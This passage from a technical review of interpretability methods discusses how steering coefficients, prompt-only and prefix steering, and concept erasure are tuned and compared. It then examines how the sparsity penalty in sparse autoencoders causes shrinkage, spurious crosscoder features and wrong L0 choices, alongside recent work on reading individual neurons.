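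The gains on other tasks are harder to interpret because the method trains so many parameters. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the method trains about 131,000 parameters where the original has one. Hsu and colleagues tested what these parameters could do without the concept direction by replacing it with a random one. The table shows the improvement over the unsteered model in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

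| Task | Concept direction, fixed α | Concept direction, contextual α | Random direction, contextual α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornate vocabulary | 75 | 70 | 7 |
| Positive sentiment | 75 | 77 | 37 |
| Adding a short summary | 24 | 33 | 6 |
| Step-by-step mathematics | 18 | 52 | 50 |
| Translation | 26 | 47 | 56 |
| Avoiding repetition | 54 | 89 | 90 |

For ornate vocabulary, the direction matters a great deal and a fixed α is enough. For mathematics, translation and repetition, the contextual coefficient helps a lot, but it works about as well with a random direction as with the concept direction. The gain on those tasks therefore can't come from applying the right amount of a concept such as "step-by-step reasoning". With a fixed α, random directions achieved little on most tasks. Most of the gain seems to come from the trained coefficients, and the method behaves more like a small fine-tuning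 of the network.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the contextual version scored 86.5 per cent. Hsu and colleagues also trained one fixed coefficient per layer with the same objective, and this reached 54.3. A single trained coefficient reached 49.0, and grid search did better than either, at 65.1. If separate coefficients per layer added the same five points to the grid search, it would reach about 70. A competing method that only decides how far to switch a fixed push on or off scored 67.7. So the contextual version keeps its advantage after a fairly careful search for fixed coefficients, but on several tasks that advantage comes from flexibility and isn't evidence about how the model represents the concept.

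No theory predicts what $c$ should be, either. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave it to future work to find rules that adapt α to the prompt.

### Separating angle from length

A fixed α turns long vectors less than short ones, and its effect also depends on the starting angle. Suppose we want the steered vector to have a cosine of 0.5 with the concept direction. A vector of length 100 needs α = 58 if it starts at right angles to that direction, and 77 if it starts with a cosine of −0.2.

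Aparin and Gaintseva replace α with two numbers, a target cosine γ and a length factor $k$:

$$h' = k\,|h|\,\big(\gamma\, s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;u\big).$$

Here $s$ is the unit vector in the concept direction, and $u$ is the unit vector along the part of $h$ perpendicular to $s$. At $k = 1$, the formula rotates $h$ without changing its length. It assumes that the angle determines how strongly the vector expresses the concept.

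The evidence for that assumption is good, at least for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. In seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, linear classifiers recognized these concepts about as well from a vector's direction alone as from the full vector, but did little better than chance from its length alone.

Length still affects text quality. At γ = 0.7, raising $k$ from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the target behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The best $k$ could be higher than 1.2, the largest value Aparin and Gaintseva tried.

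Ordinary addition lengthens the vector. If $h$ starts at right angles to $s$, adding enough of $s$ to reach a cosine of 0.7 gives a vector 1.4 times as long as $h$. Aparin and Gaintseva also tested addition with α chosen separately for each token to reach the target cosine. At high strengths, this damaged the text much less than pure rotation did. So adding a vector is no worse than rotating one, and the original method's geometric error is using one α for tokens at different angles and lengths.

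They suggest that a longer vector has more room for information besides the concept. But multiplying the whole vector by 1.2 doesn't change the proportion of concept to everything else, and the next layer's normalization removes the factor. The scaling does make the vector larger relative to what later layers add to it. If those layers respond badly to an unusual vector, a longer one would dilute their response. Measuring the later additions at $k = 1$ and $k = 1.2$ would help distinguish the two explanations.

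The comparison with fixed α was reasonably fair. Aparin and Gaintseva adjusted each fixed-strength method until its average cosine matched the target, so none of them lost because of a badly chosen strength. But all methods used one layer per model, and γ and $k$ still need tuning. Equal angles also can't be expected to help on prompts where moving towards $s$ makes the desired answer less likely.

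### Training the coefficient and steering only the prompt

Steering every token may also apply the vector in the wrong places, since each new token attends to earlier steered tokens. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) add αv to only a few prompt tokens, such as the first two and last two. They call this a prompt-only steering vector (PrOSV) and train α and v together.

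Training α doesn't make the formula more flexible, because the model receives only the product αv. But keeping α and v separate does change how training proceeds. The optimizer changes each coordinate of v by a roughly fixed step, say 0.04, which changes the same coordinate of αv by 0.04 when α = 1 and by 4 when α = 100.

Bao and colleagues derive how to set the learning rates for the steering vector v and its coefficient α as the model's width $n$ grows. If the rate for v shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the rate for α should grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. On Gemma 2 2B, vectors trained with α fixed at 1 scored 0.072 out of 2 in an earlier study, while vectors trained jointly with α scored 0.736. The trained α is best understood as an optimizer setting, and we can learn little about the concept from its value.

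The main comparison separates the effect of joint training from that of placement. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine how well the text expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how well it reads. All the vectors compared were trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, α searched for each vector | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
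| Every token, α trained with v | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| A few prompt tokens, α trained with v | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Written prompt, no steering | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

Training α gives almost the same scores as searching for it, so its main benefit here is convenience. Someone must still search for good learning rates and starting sizes, but Bao and colleagues do this once per layer instead of once per vector. With a simpler training objective, joint training helped more, by 0.03 to 0.12 points. Restricting steering to the prompt helped in every case, though only slightly on the two Gemma models.

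Placement had a much larger effect on other abilities. Qwen2.5 32B solved 97 per cent of school mathematics problems without steering, 7 per cent with every token steered and 79 per cent with only prompt tokens steered. Its steering score on those problems was also higher with prompt-only steering (1.08 against 0.90), which is good evidence that steering every token was a mistake there. For Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding accuracies were 79, 6 and 50 per cent, but prompt-only steering lowered the steering score from 0.70 to 0.39. It may therefore have reduced the small model's accuracy less partly because it had a weaker steering effect.

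### Steering only the first tokens

The PrOSV result depends on vectors trained for use on the prompt, and Bao and colleagues warn that a vector made for use at every token can't simply be moved to the prompt. Prefix Steering, from October 2026, tests placement with ordinary mean-difference vectors. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) add αv at the final prompt token, or at that token and the next four, and then stop steering. They assume that this early change affects the later text through attention and the words the model has already written.

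They also work out how much stronger a push at one token must be to replace a push at many. Let $a_i$ be the attention weight that a later token gives to position $i$, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Then a push at position $j$ alone should have the coefficient

$$\alpha_j = \alpha\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j},$$

where $S$ is the set of positions that would otherwise all receive α. With 128 positions that get equal attention, α = 0.1 at each corresponds to 12.8 at one. The match is exact for one attention head if steering doesn't change the attention weights. In OLMo 3 7B, where it does change them, the predicted strength still gave the closest match among those tested.

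The formula suggests why one α can be too weak at the start of an answer and too strong later. As the answer gets longer, a growing share of attention goes to steered tokens, so the same α has a larger total effect. A short prefix prevents this build-up.

Zhu and Zhu tested steering for sentiment, politeness, safety and the format of mathematical answers on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token and preserved more accuracy on other tasks. Steering at the end of the prompt could change the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. But steering every token sometimes gave stronger control, and a written prompt worked well for sentiment and politeness.

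Zhu and Zhu chose α from the same four values (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10) for each duration, but this grid may have been unfair to full steering. If full steering works best at 0.4, for example, the nearest options are 0.1, which may be too weak, and 1, which may ruin the text. They also tried strengths that decay over time or adapt to the model's state, and none consistently beat the short prefix on both control and accuracy. That makes it more likely that the problem is where steering is applied rather than how strongly, but a finer grid for full steering would be a simple check.

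### Where zero is

To remove a concept, researchers often set its component to zero, replacing $h$ with $h - (s \cdot h)s$. But the component also includes whatever all texts have in common, so a component of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the concept is absent.

Suppose texts about dogs have an average component of 12 along a "dog" direction, and texts on other topics have an average of 8. Setting the component to zero takes a dog text past the ordinary range and leaves it further from other texts than it was before. An affine edit can use the measured average as its reference point instead:

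$$h' = h - (s \cdot h - 8)\,s.$$

*Representation Surgery* (2024) argues for α = 1 much as Im and Li do. The smallest affine edit, in the least-squares sense, that gives one group of texts the average of another is a shift by the difference between the two averages. Using this shift as a fixed steering vector creates a related problem, because it is right only for texts that start in the first group. Subtracting 4 takes the average dog text from 12 to 8, but it also takes an ordinary text from 8 to 4.

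Concept erasure offers a formula that adjusts to the starting point without any tuning. *MidSteer* (2026) describes LEACE, a method by Belrose and colleagues, as the affine edit that disturbs the vectors least while leaving no covariance between them and the concept label. For a concept that is either present or absent, the edit is

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta,$$

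where δ is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the average of all the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. The fraction measures how much of the concept a vector contains relative to the average, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ discounts directions that vary a lot for other reasons. In the dog example, with equally many texts in each group and equal variation in every direction within them, the edits do the following to the component along $s$:

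| Edit | Dog text at 9 | Dog text at 12 | Dog text at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set to the average for other topics | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Shift by the difference between averages | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| LEACE | 10 | 10 | 10 |

LEACE moves both groups of texts to 10 because it is designed to make them indistinguishable on average. If the goal is instead to make a dog text resemble an ordinary one, the right target is 8. Zero is the wrong reference point for either goal.

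Like the contextual coefficient of Hsu and colleagues, LEACE multiplies a fixed direction by an affine function of $h$. But every number in LEACE comes from averages and covariances, so a good result can't come from trying strengths until one works. This makes it a useful baseline for contextual methods that remove a concept.

It removes only what a linear method can find. If dog texts were spread widely around 10 and other texts narrowly around it, the averages would match, but a non-linear classifier could still tell many of them apart, and later layers might too.

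Researchers can check for a wrong reference point before they tune anything. If the average component in ordinary texts is near zero, the two kinds of edit are nearly the same. If the average is 8 and the gap between groups is 4, as in the example, zero is unlikely to work well as the reference point.

### What counts as an equal search

A fixed vector can look worse than it is when too little effort goes into finding a good layer and coefficient for it. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) treats this choice as a search with a budget of 50 trials. Nine coefficients and 32 layers give 288 combinations, so 50 trials cover at most 17 per cent of them. A guided search, which uses earlier results to choose the next trial, found strong settings more reliably than an evenly spaced grid with the same budget. When a new method outperforms a fixed vector tuned on a coarse grid, the difference may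 therefore be due to the coarse grid.

Some gains remain when every method is tuned equally. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), which steers only selected coordinates of a vector, gave every competing method the same full sweep, and its own method still performed best. Its accuracy on a test of commonsense reasoning varied by only 1.5 per cent for α between 20 and 50, so its advantage there didn't depend on a precise choice of α.

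When a new method has more numbers to fit than the simple one, a fair comparison needs more than an equal number of trials. A better control gives the simple method the same freedom to fit but leaves out the supposed repair. Hsu and colleagues use random directions as this kind of control for concept directions, and jointly trained vectors on every token serve as the control for PrOSV. For Prefix Steering, the control would be a single push at a randomly chosen prompt token, with its own search for α. If that worked as well as a push at the final token, the benefit would come from steering less rather than from steering in the right place.

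## The sparsity penalty in sparse autoencoders

The sparsity penalty λ is less visible than the steering coefficient α. Researchers can change α and see the text change, but they choose λ before training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and it affects every activation they read afterwards. The penalty is meant to make the SAE use few features for each input, but it also makes those features' activations too small and can change which features the SAE learns.

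### Why the penalty shrinks activations

Suppose an SAE has one feature, and its direction is already correct. On some text the feature's true strength is $x$, and the SAE gives it the activation $f$. The training loss for that text is

$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda f.$$

The derivative with respect to $f$ is $-2(x - f) + \lambda$, which is zero at

$$f = x - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

If $x$ is below λ/2, the loss is lowest at $f = 0$, because activations can't be negative. With λ = 0.2, every active feature loses 0.1:

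| True strength | Activation | Multiplier needed to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | None works |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 1.02 |

This underestimate is called shrinkage. Because the penalty subtracts a fixed amount, no single multiplier can undo it. Suppose strengths of 1 and 0.3 are equally common, and the penalty reduces them to 0.9 and 0.2. The best multiplier for both is 1.13, which raises 0.9 to 1.02, slightly too large, and 0.2 to 0.23, still about a quarter too small.

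The effect is older than SAEs. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that Tibshirani described it in 1996 for regressions that penalize the sizes of their coefficients. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that overly small activations distort the reconstructed vector and can worsen the language model's predictions when it runs on the reconstruction.

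### A value of λ means nothing on its own

Two papers can report very different values of λ for the same SAE if they define the reconstruction error differently. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) used λ = 0.002 on vectors of 512 numbers and averaged the squared error over the 512 coordinates. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) summed the squared error instead. With a summed error, the equivalent λ is about 1.02 (0.002 × 512), and by the formula above, each activation loses about 0.51.

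λ also depends on the lengths of the dictionary directions, which is why designers fix them at 1. This remedy already appears in *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013), a paper on networks for images. Other recipes multiply each activation by the length of its direction inside the penalty, so that lengthening a direction saves nothing.

Many recipes first rescale the inputs, multiplying all the vectors from a layer by one constant so that their average length takes a standard value. This removes one reason the same λ behaves differently in different layers, but there may be others, since some layers may need more features. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, Wright and Sharkey's λ of 0.002 gave an L0 (the average number of active features per token) of 13 in the first layer and 81 in the sixth. Hu, in a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar spread, from roughly 10 to roughly 100, when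 training SAEs on several layers at once. Hu also expects shrinkage to be worse for longer vectors. At a fixed λ the formula gives the opposite, because a large activation loses the same amount as a small one, and so a smaller fraction of its value.

### From rescaling to thresholds

Wright and Sharkey measured shrinkage by comparing the lengths of reconstructed and original vectors. In the first five layers of Pythia-70M, the reconstructions were 84 to 89 per cent as long as the originals on average. In the sixth they were 99.5 per cent as long.

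To repair this, they gave each feature its own multiplier, froze the rest of the SAE, and trained the multipliers without the penalty. This reduced the reconstruction error by 6 per cent and closed 16 per cent of the perplexity gap, the extra prediction error when the language model runs on reconstructions. Training the dictionary directions too raised these figures to 9 and 24 per cent. When they let the encoder change, far more features became active, so they abandoned that version.

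The fitted multipliers also test the one-feature formula, which predicts that weak features need larger multipliers and that frequency makes no difference. The multipliers did fall with strength (a correlation of −0.71 with log strength), but they rose with frequency (0.79), which Wright and Sharkey could not explain. So the formula is at best incomplete for a real SAE. One multiplier per feature can't fully correct the problem anyway, because the same feature may have a strength of 1 on one text and 0.3 on another.

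Rajamanoharan and colleagues raised a further objection to rescaling. The penalty acts throughout training, so it can also push the dictionary towards the wrong directions, and stretching the activations afterwards doesn't correct those. They proposed the gated SAE, which splits the encoder's work in two:

$$z_i = \mathbf{1}[\text{gate}_i > 0] \times \max(0, \text{magnitude}_i).$$

The gate determines whether feature $i$ is active, and the magnitude determines how strongly. The penalty applies only to the gate. Gradient-based training can't use the gate's step from 0 to 1, just as it can't use a count of active features, so the method penalizes the gate's score before the step. It also adds a loss term that is lower when the decoder can rebuild the vector from the gate scores.

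The extra term increases the compute for each training step by 50 per cent, so the researchers gave the ordinary SAEs in the comparison 50 per cent more features. Gated SAEs still needed only about half as many active features for a similar reconstruction, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Human raters found features from the two kinds of SAE similarly interpretable.

"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" tests for shrinkage by finding the single multiplier that would most improve an SAE's reconstructions, which is 1 if there is no overall bias. It reports that gated SAEs pass this test in the usual range of settings. However, the test measures only the average bias. In the example above, activations already multiplied by 1.13 would pass even though the weak one would still be a quarter too small.

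The gate and the magnitude use the same directions and differ only in scale and bias, so a gated encoder is equivalent to an ordinary one with a threshold. A feature's value passes through unchanged if it is above the threshold and becomes zero otherwise. With a threshold of 0.1, strengths of 1, 0.3 and 0.05 give activations of 1, 0.3 and 0. These are the activations from the first table with the missing 0.1 added back to every active feature.

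A JumpReLU SAE learns such a threshold for each feature directly. It still needs a penalty, or it would make everything active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, use a version from Anthropic with the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, z_i\, |d_i|\big),$$

where $|d_i|$ is the length of the feature's direction. Since tanh levels off at 1, this is close to counting the active features, and a strong activation pays almost nothing for being stronger. Weak activations are less well protected. If $c = 4$ and the direction has length 1, the sum rises by 0.005 per unit of activation at a strength of 1, but by 1.2 at a strength of 0.3, which is more than under the original penalty. Training the threshold also requires an invented derivative with a width of its own. So this repair reduces shrinkage for strong features at the price of two more constants.

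TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest activations for each token and set the others to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. BatchTopK, a variant, keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so $k$ is the average number kept per token and a complicated token can have more active features than a simple one.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives direct evidence that the penalty causes shrinkage. It follows a procedure by Gao and colleagues that records which features an SAE activates, freezes that selection and the dictionary, and refits only the sizes of the activations. For an SAE with the original penalty, refitting closed 91 per cent of the reconstruction gap and raised the activations by nearly a quarter on average. Refitting also improved a TopK SAE's reconstructions somewhat but left its average activation unchanged. The 91 per cent isn't comparable with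 Wright and Sharkey's 6 per cent, because they allowed only one multiplier per feature, while this test could change each activation on each input separately.

| SAE | Which features are active | What the researcher sets | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Those whose activation stays above zero | λ | Yes |
| Gated | Those with a positive gate score | λ, on the gate only | No overall bias |
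| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold | λ, and constants for the penalty and the threshold's derivative | Little for strong activations |
| TopK | The $k$ largest for each token | $k$ | No systematic bias |

TopK also solves the problem of units. If every vector becomes three times longer, every activation becomes three times larger, and the same $k$ activations are still the largest. But a researcher still has to choose $k$, which sets the L0 directly, without a penalty. A researcher who uses λ sets the penalty on activation and finds out the L0 afterwards. Neither method provides a reason to choose one L0 over another.

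### Features that only seemed new

Shrinkage can produce false findings as well as inaccurate values. A crosscoder is an SAE trained jointly on two models, such as a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. Each feature has one activation and a separate direction for each model. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced the method in 2024, looked for features whose base-model direction had zero length. These "chat-only" features looked like concepts that fine-tuning had created.

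Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the sparsity penalty can make a crosscoder present a concept as chat-only when both models have it. The penalty on each feature is λ times its activation times the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, one for each model. With a single feature, this reduces the concept's strength in each model by λ/2, to a minimum of 0. Suppose the strength is 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and λ is 0.2. The crosscoder then gives the concept a strength of 0.9 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

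They found another cause of the same mistake and called it Latent Decoupling. The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one shared feature, or with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same texts. The penalty is the same in both cases because it adds the lengths either way. With BatchTopK, the pair would use two places instead of one, so training discourages the pair.

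Their test for these errors itself uses fitted multipliers. They find the factor by which to multiply a chat-only feature's chat direction so that it best reproduces the base model's vectors, then divide this by the corresponding factor for the chat model. The ratio should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for one equally present in both.

To tell the two errors apart, the researchers repeat the calculation separately on the parts the crosscoder did and did not reconstruct. In the example, the unreconstructed part is 0.1 in both the base model (0.1 minus 0) and the chat model (1 minus 0.9), so the ratio is 1, which indicates Complete Shrinkage. In a case of Latent Decoupling, the concept appears in the reconstructed part of the base vectors, where another feature has supplied it.

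Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder with the sparsity penalty and one with BatchTopK, each with an L0 of 100, on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder with the penalty had 3,176 chat-only features, many more than the BatchTopK one. Most of them failed the test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed. The same pattern appeared in crosscoders that other researchers had trained with the penalty and in comparisons of other pairs of models.

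A causal experiment supports the diagnosis. The researchers added selected chat features to the base model's vectors, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how much this closed the gap to the real chat model's predictions. They ranked BatchTopK's features by how much longer the chat direction was than the base direction. The top half closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens they scored, and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. When the features had been trained with the penalty, the half ranked as most chat-specific did no better than the other half. When they ranked those same features by the multiplier test instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's.

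With all their features, both crosscoders closed 78 per cent of the gap over those early tokens, so the penalty had not destroyed the information. It had corrupted the lengths that researchers were using to decide which concepts were new. Both crosscoders had the same L0, so the problem came from the form of the penalty and not from the number of active features.

The surviving features are plausible products of chat training. They include several triggers for refusing a request, as well as features for false statements by the user and questions about the model's own experiences. Even the repaired method can't determine whether chat training created a concept or only changed when an existing one becomes active. Over full responses, the part of the chat vectors that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct also accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference as the part they did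 reconstruct.

### What goes wrong when L0 is wrong

Researchers who introduce a new kind of SAE usually plot its reconstruction error against L0. They consider the method with the lower error at each L0 better, and treat the choice of L0 as a matter of preference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE trained with the wrong L0 learns wrong features, and that SAEs with wrong features can score better on these plots.

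The experiments used artificial data so that the right answer was known. In the main toy model, 50 concepts each have their own direction in a 100-dimensional space, all at right angles to one another. The most common concept occurs about seven times as often as the rarest, and random correlations make some pairs occur together more or less often than chance. On average, 11 concepts are present at a time, so the true L0 is 11.

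One experiment compared BatchTopK SAEs with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the SAE recovered all 50 directions. At 5, every feature mixed several concepts, and the features for common concepts were especially bad. At 18, the SAE also mixed concepts, but many features were still correct.

In a smaller model with five concepts, the correlations between concepts determined how the features mixed. One concept was correlated with the other four, and the true L0 was 2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct answer and trained it with L0 set to 1.8. The other four features each picked up a small positive amount of the first concept when the correlation was positive, and a small negative amount when it was negative. With no correlation, nothing mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that in a language model, a feature for French poetry might come to include a negative amount of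 Harry Potter because the two rarely occur together.

Mixing happens because it lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose A and B are concepts at right angles, each with a strength of 1. A fifth of texts contain only A, a fifth only B, a fifth both, and the rest neither. The SAE has two features but may use only one per text. With the correct directions, its squared error is 1 on texts that contain both concepts and 0 on all others. If the direction for A is tilted about 32 degrees towards B, the error on texts with only A rises from 0 to 0.28, but the error on texts with both falls from 1 to 0.11. The average error drops from 0.20 to 0.08, so training will move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

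In the large toy model, the SAE trained at L0 = 5 had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, restricted to five active features, had an error of 4.88. Someone comparing the two on the standard plot would therefore reject the correct dictionary.

This differs from two other known faults of SAEs. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that an SAE also merges correlated concepts when its dictionary has fewer entries than there are concepts. The problem here is instead that the SAE can use too few features at one time, though reconstruction error drives the merging in both cases. In feature absorption, discussed below, the pressure for sparsity drives the merging.

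The direction L0 changes during training also matters. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 ended with the correct features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. If this holds for real models, a researcher who is unsure of the right L0 should start too high.

### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a sign of mixing that they could see in the SAE itself. They used the average overlap between dictionary directions:

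$$c_{\text{dec}} = \text{average over all pairs } i<j \text{ of } |\cos(d_i, d_j)|.$$

Two correct directions at right angles have a cosine of 0. After the 32-degree tilt in the example, the cosine is 0.53. When many features contain pieces of the same concepts, their directions overlap and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. In the toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at L0 = 11. The minimum was still near the true L0 when the 50 concepts were squeezed into 40 dimensions, which forces the true directions to overlap slightly.

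They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at a range of L0 values. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. As an independent check, they tested simple classifiers on more than 100 tasks that involved recognizing a labelled concept from a handful of SAE features. Scores peaked at about the same L0. They conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse, since many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for large models.

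The evidence that commonly used L0 values are too low is stronger than the evidence that the right value is 200. In the Llama model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ has a clear minimum. In layer 5 of Gemma, it is almost flat over a wide range, and its lowest point isn't where the classifiers do best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. They tested only a few layers of two small models.

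They also suspect that low L0 explains some of the poor results of steering with SAE features, because pushing along a mixed direction adds several concepts and subtracts others. Comparing the steering effects of matched features from SAEs trained at an L0 of 50 and an L0 of 200 would test this directly.

In the toy model, the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ rather than falling steadily as λ rose. Within that range, the precise λ hardly matters, and L0 reflects the data more than the researcher's choice. A similar plateau in a language model would be good evidence that its L0 reflects more than the researcher's preference.

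### Is there a correct L0 at all?

The toy model contains a definite list of concepts because its designers wrote one, but a language model may not contain such a list. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the word "feature" only for what an SAE has learned, and argue that a faithful, sparse and interpretable description would be useful even if the theory behind SAEs is false. On that view, different L0 values give descriptions at different levels of detail, and the best one depends on the purpose.

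Hierarchies of concepts illustrate the problem. Suppose every text about dogs contains a "dog" direction, and texts about poodles also contain a second direction at right angles to it, each with a strength of 1. If a dictionary has one feature for each direction, a poodle text activates both and the penalty is 2λ. If a dictionary instead has a "dog" feature and a combined "poodle" feature, a poodle text needs only the "poodle" feature, with a strength of 1.41, and the penalty is 1.41λ. Both dictionaries can rebuild every text exactly, but their L0 values differ.

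The penalty favours the combined version, in which the "dog" feature does not activate on poodles. *A is for Absorption* found this effect in real SAEs, where features that seem to stand for one concept fail to activate on some examples of it because a more specific feature has absorbed them. It attributes the effect to optimizing for sparsity. This is an error for a researcher who wants to detect every text about dogs, but harmless for one who only wants a short description. Examining later layers could settle which version better describes the model's computation. If those layers respond to the "dog" direction in the same way for poodles as for other dogs, the version with separate features is the better description.

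Non-negative activations are also a convention. They require two features to represent a pair of opposites, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* questions whether opposites need separate features.

Mathematics doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. A theorem by Donoho and Elad says that, for a given dictionary, a description with $k$ active features is the only one that sparse if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

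where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions. Gemma-2-2B's vectors have 2,304 dimensions. With 32,768 directions in that space, μ can't be lower than about 0.02, so the guarantee stops at 25 active features. This is a worst-case result, and typical descriptions may be unique well beyond it. But at an L0 of 200, the uniqueness of a description is an empirical matter.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed in 2024 to choose the SAE that gives the shortest description of the data, a criterion from information theory that doesn't assume a true list of features. As a rough illustration, naming one feature out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, and recording its strength might take 8 more, so a token with 50 active features takes 1,150 bits. With a dictionary of about a million features, a name takes 20 bits, and 41 active features take 1,148. The totals are nearly equal, so the criterion trades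 L0 against dictionary size and does not single out one L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can't be used to choose an L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, because it compares only SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error, and changing L0 changes the error. This is a real limitation, but the shortest description does have a definite L0 once someone decides how much error is tolerable. The tolerated error then replaces λ as the number to choose.

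Their own results also weaken the idea that L0 has one correct value. In the toy model with 50 concepts, an SAE with only 25 features did best at an L0 of 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common concepts were present on average. The right L0 therefore depends on the size of the dictionary. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK but between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, perhaps because each feature has its own best threshold.

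The claim that an SAE can be too sparse still holds. It follows from the theory if true concepts exist, and the classifier results support it without that assumption. But the only strong evidence that a layer has one true L0 comes from data the researchers generated themselves.

### If single neurons are already readable

Researchers turned to dictionary learning because individual neurons (here, the hidden units of an MLP) seemed unreadable. Many appeared to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. An SAE is meant to undo superposition, and its sparsity penalty encodes the assumption that few concepts are present at once.

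Several studies in 2026 found neurons much easier to interpret than that. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide, and used them to trace how models compute particular answers. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job.

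In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, so its effect is coherent even though the inputs that activate it seem unrelated. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

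An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' activations, each multiplied by that neuron's fixed output vector. Using neurons as the features therefore needs no λ and causes no shrinkage. It also avoids absorption, because no penalty favours a combined feature over two separate ones.

However, claiming that neurons are sparse again requires a cut-off. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the experts of a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. This is TopK applied to neurons, and what counts as sparse depends on how large a rise in error is tolerated.

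inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, held the tolerated rise at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number per token rose from 14,000 to 286,000. That is about 780 neurons per layer in the smallest model and 4,600 in the largest, compared with a few hundred features in a typical SAE. The comparison is loose, because SAEs usually raise the error by more than 2.9 per cent. Still, neurons may be individually readable without giving a short description of everything the model does on a token.

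These findings concern MLP neurons, while many SAEs, including Wright and Sharkey's, are applied to the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the total number of neurons that write to it, so compression is much more necessary there. If this expectation is right, the assumption behind the penalty is reasonable for SAEs on the residual stream but doubtful for those on MLP neurons.

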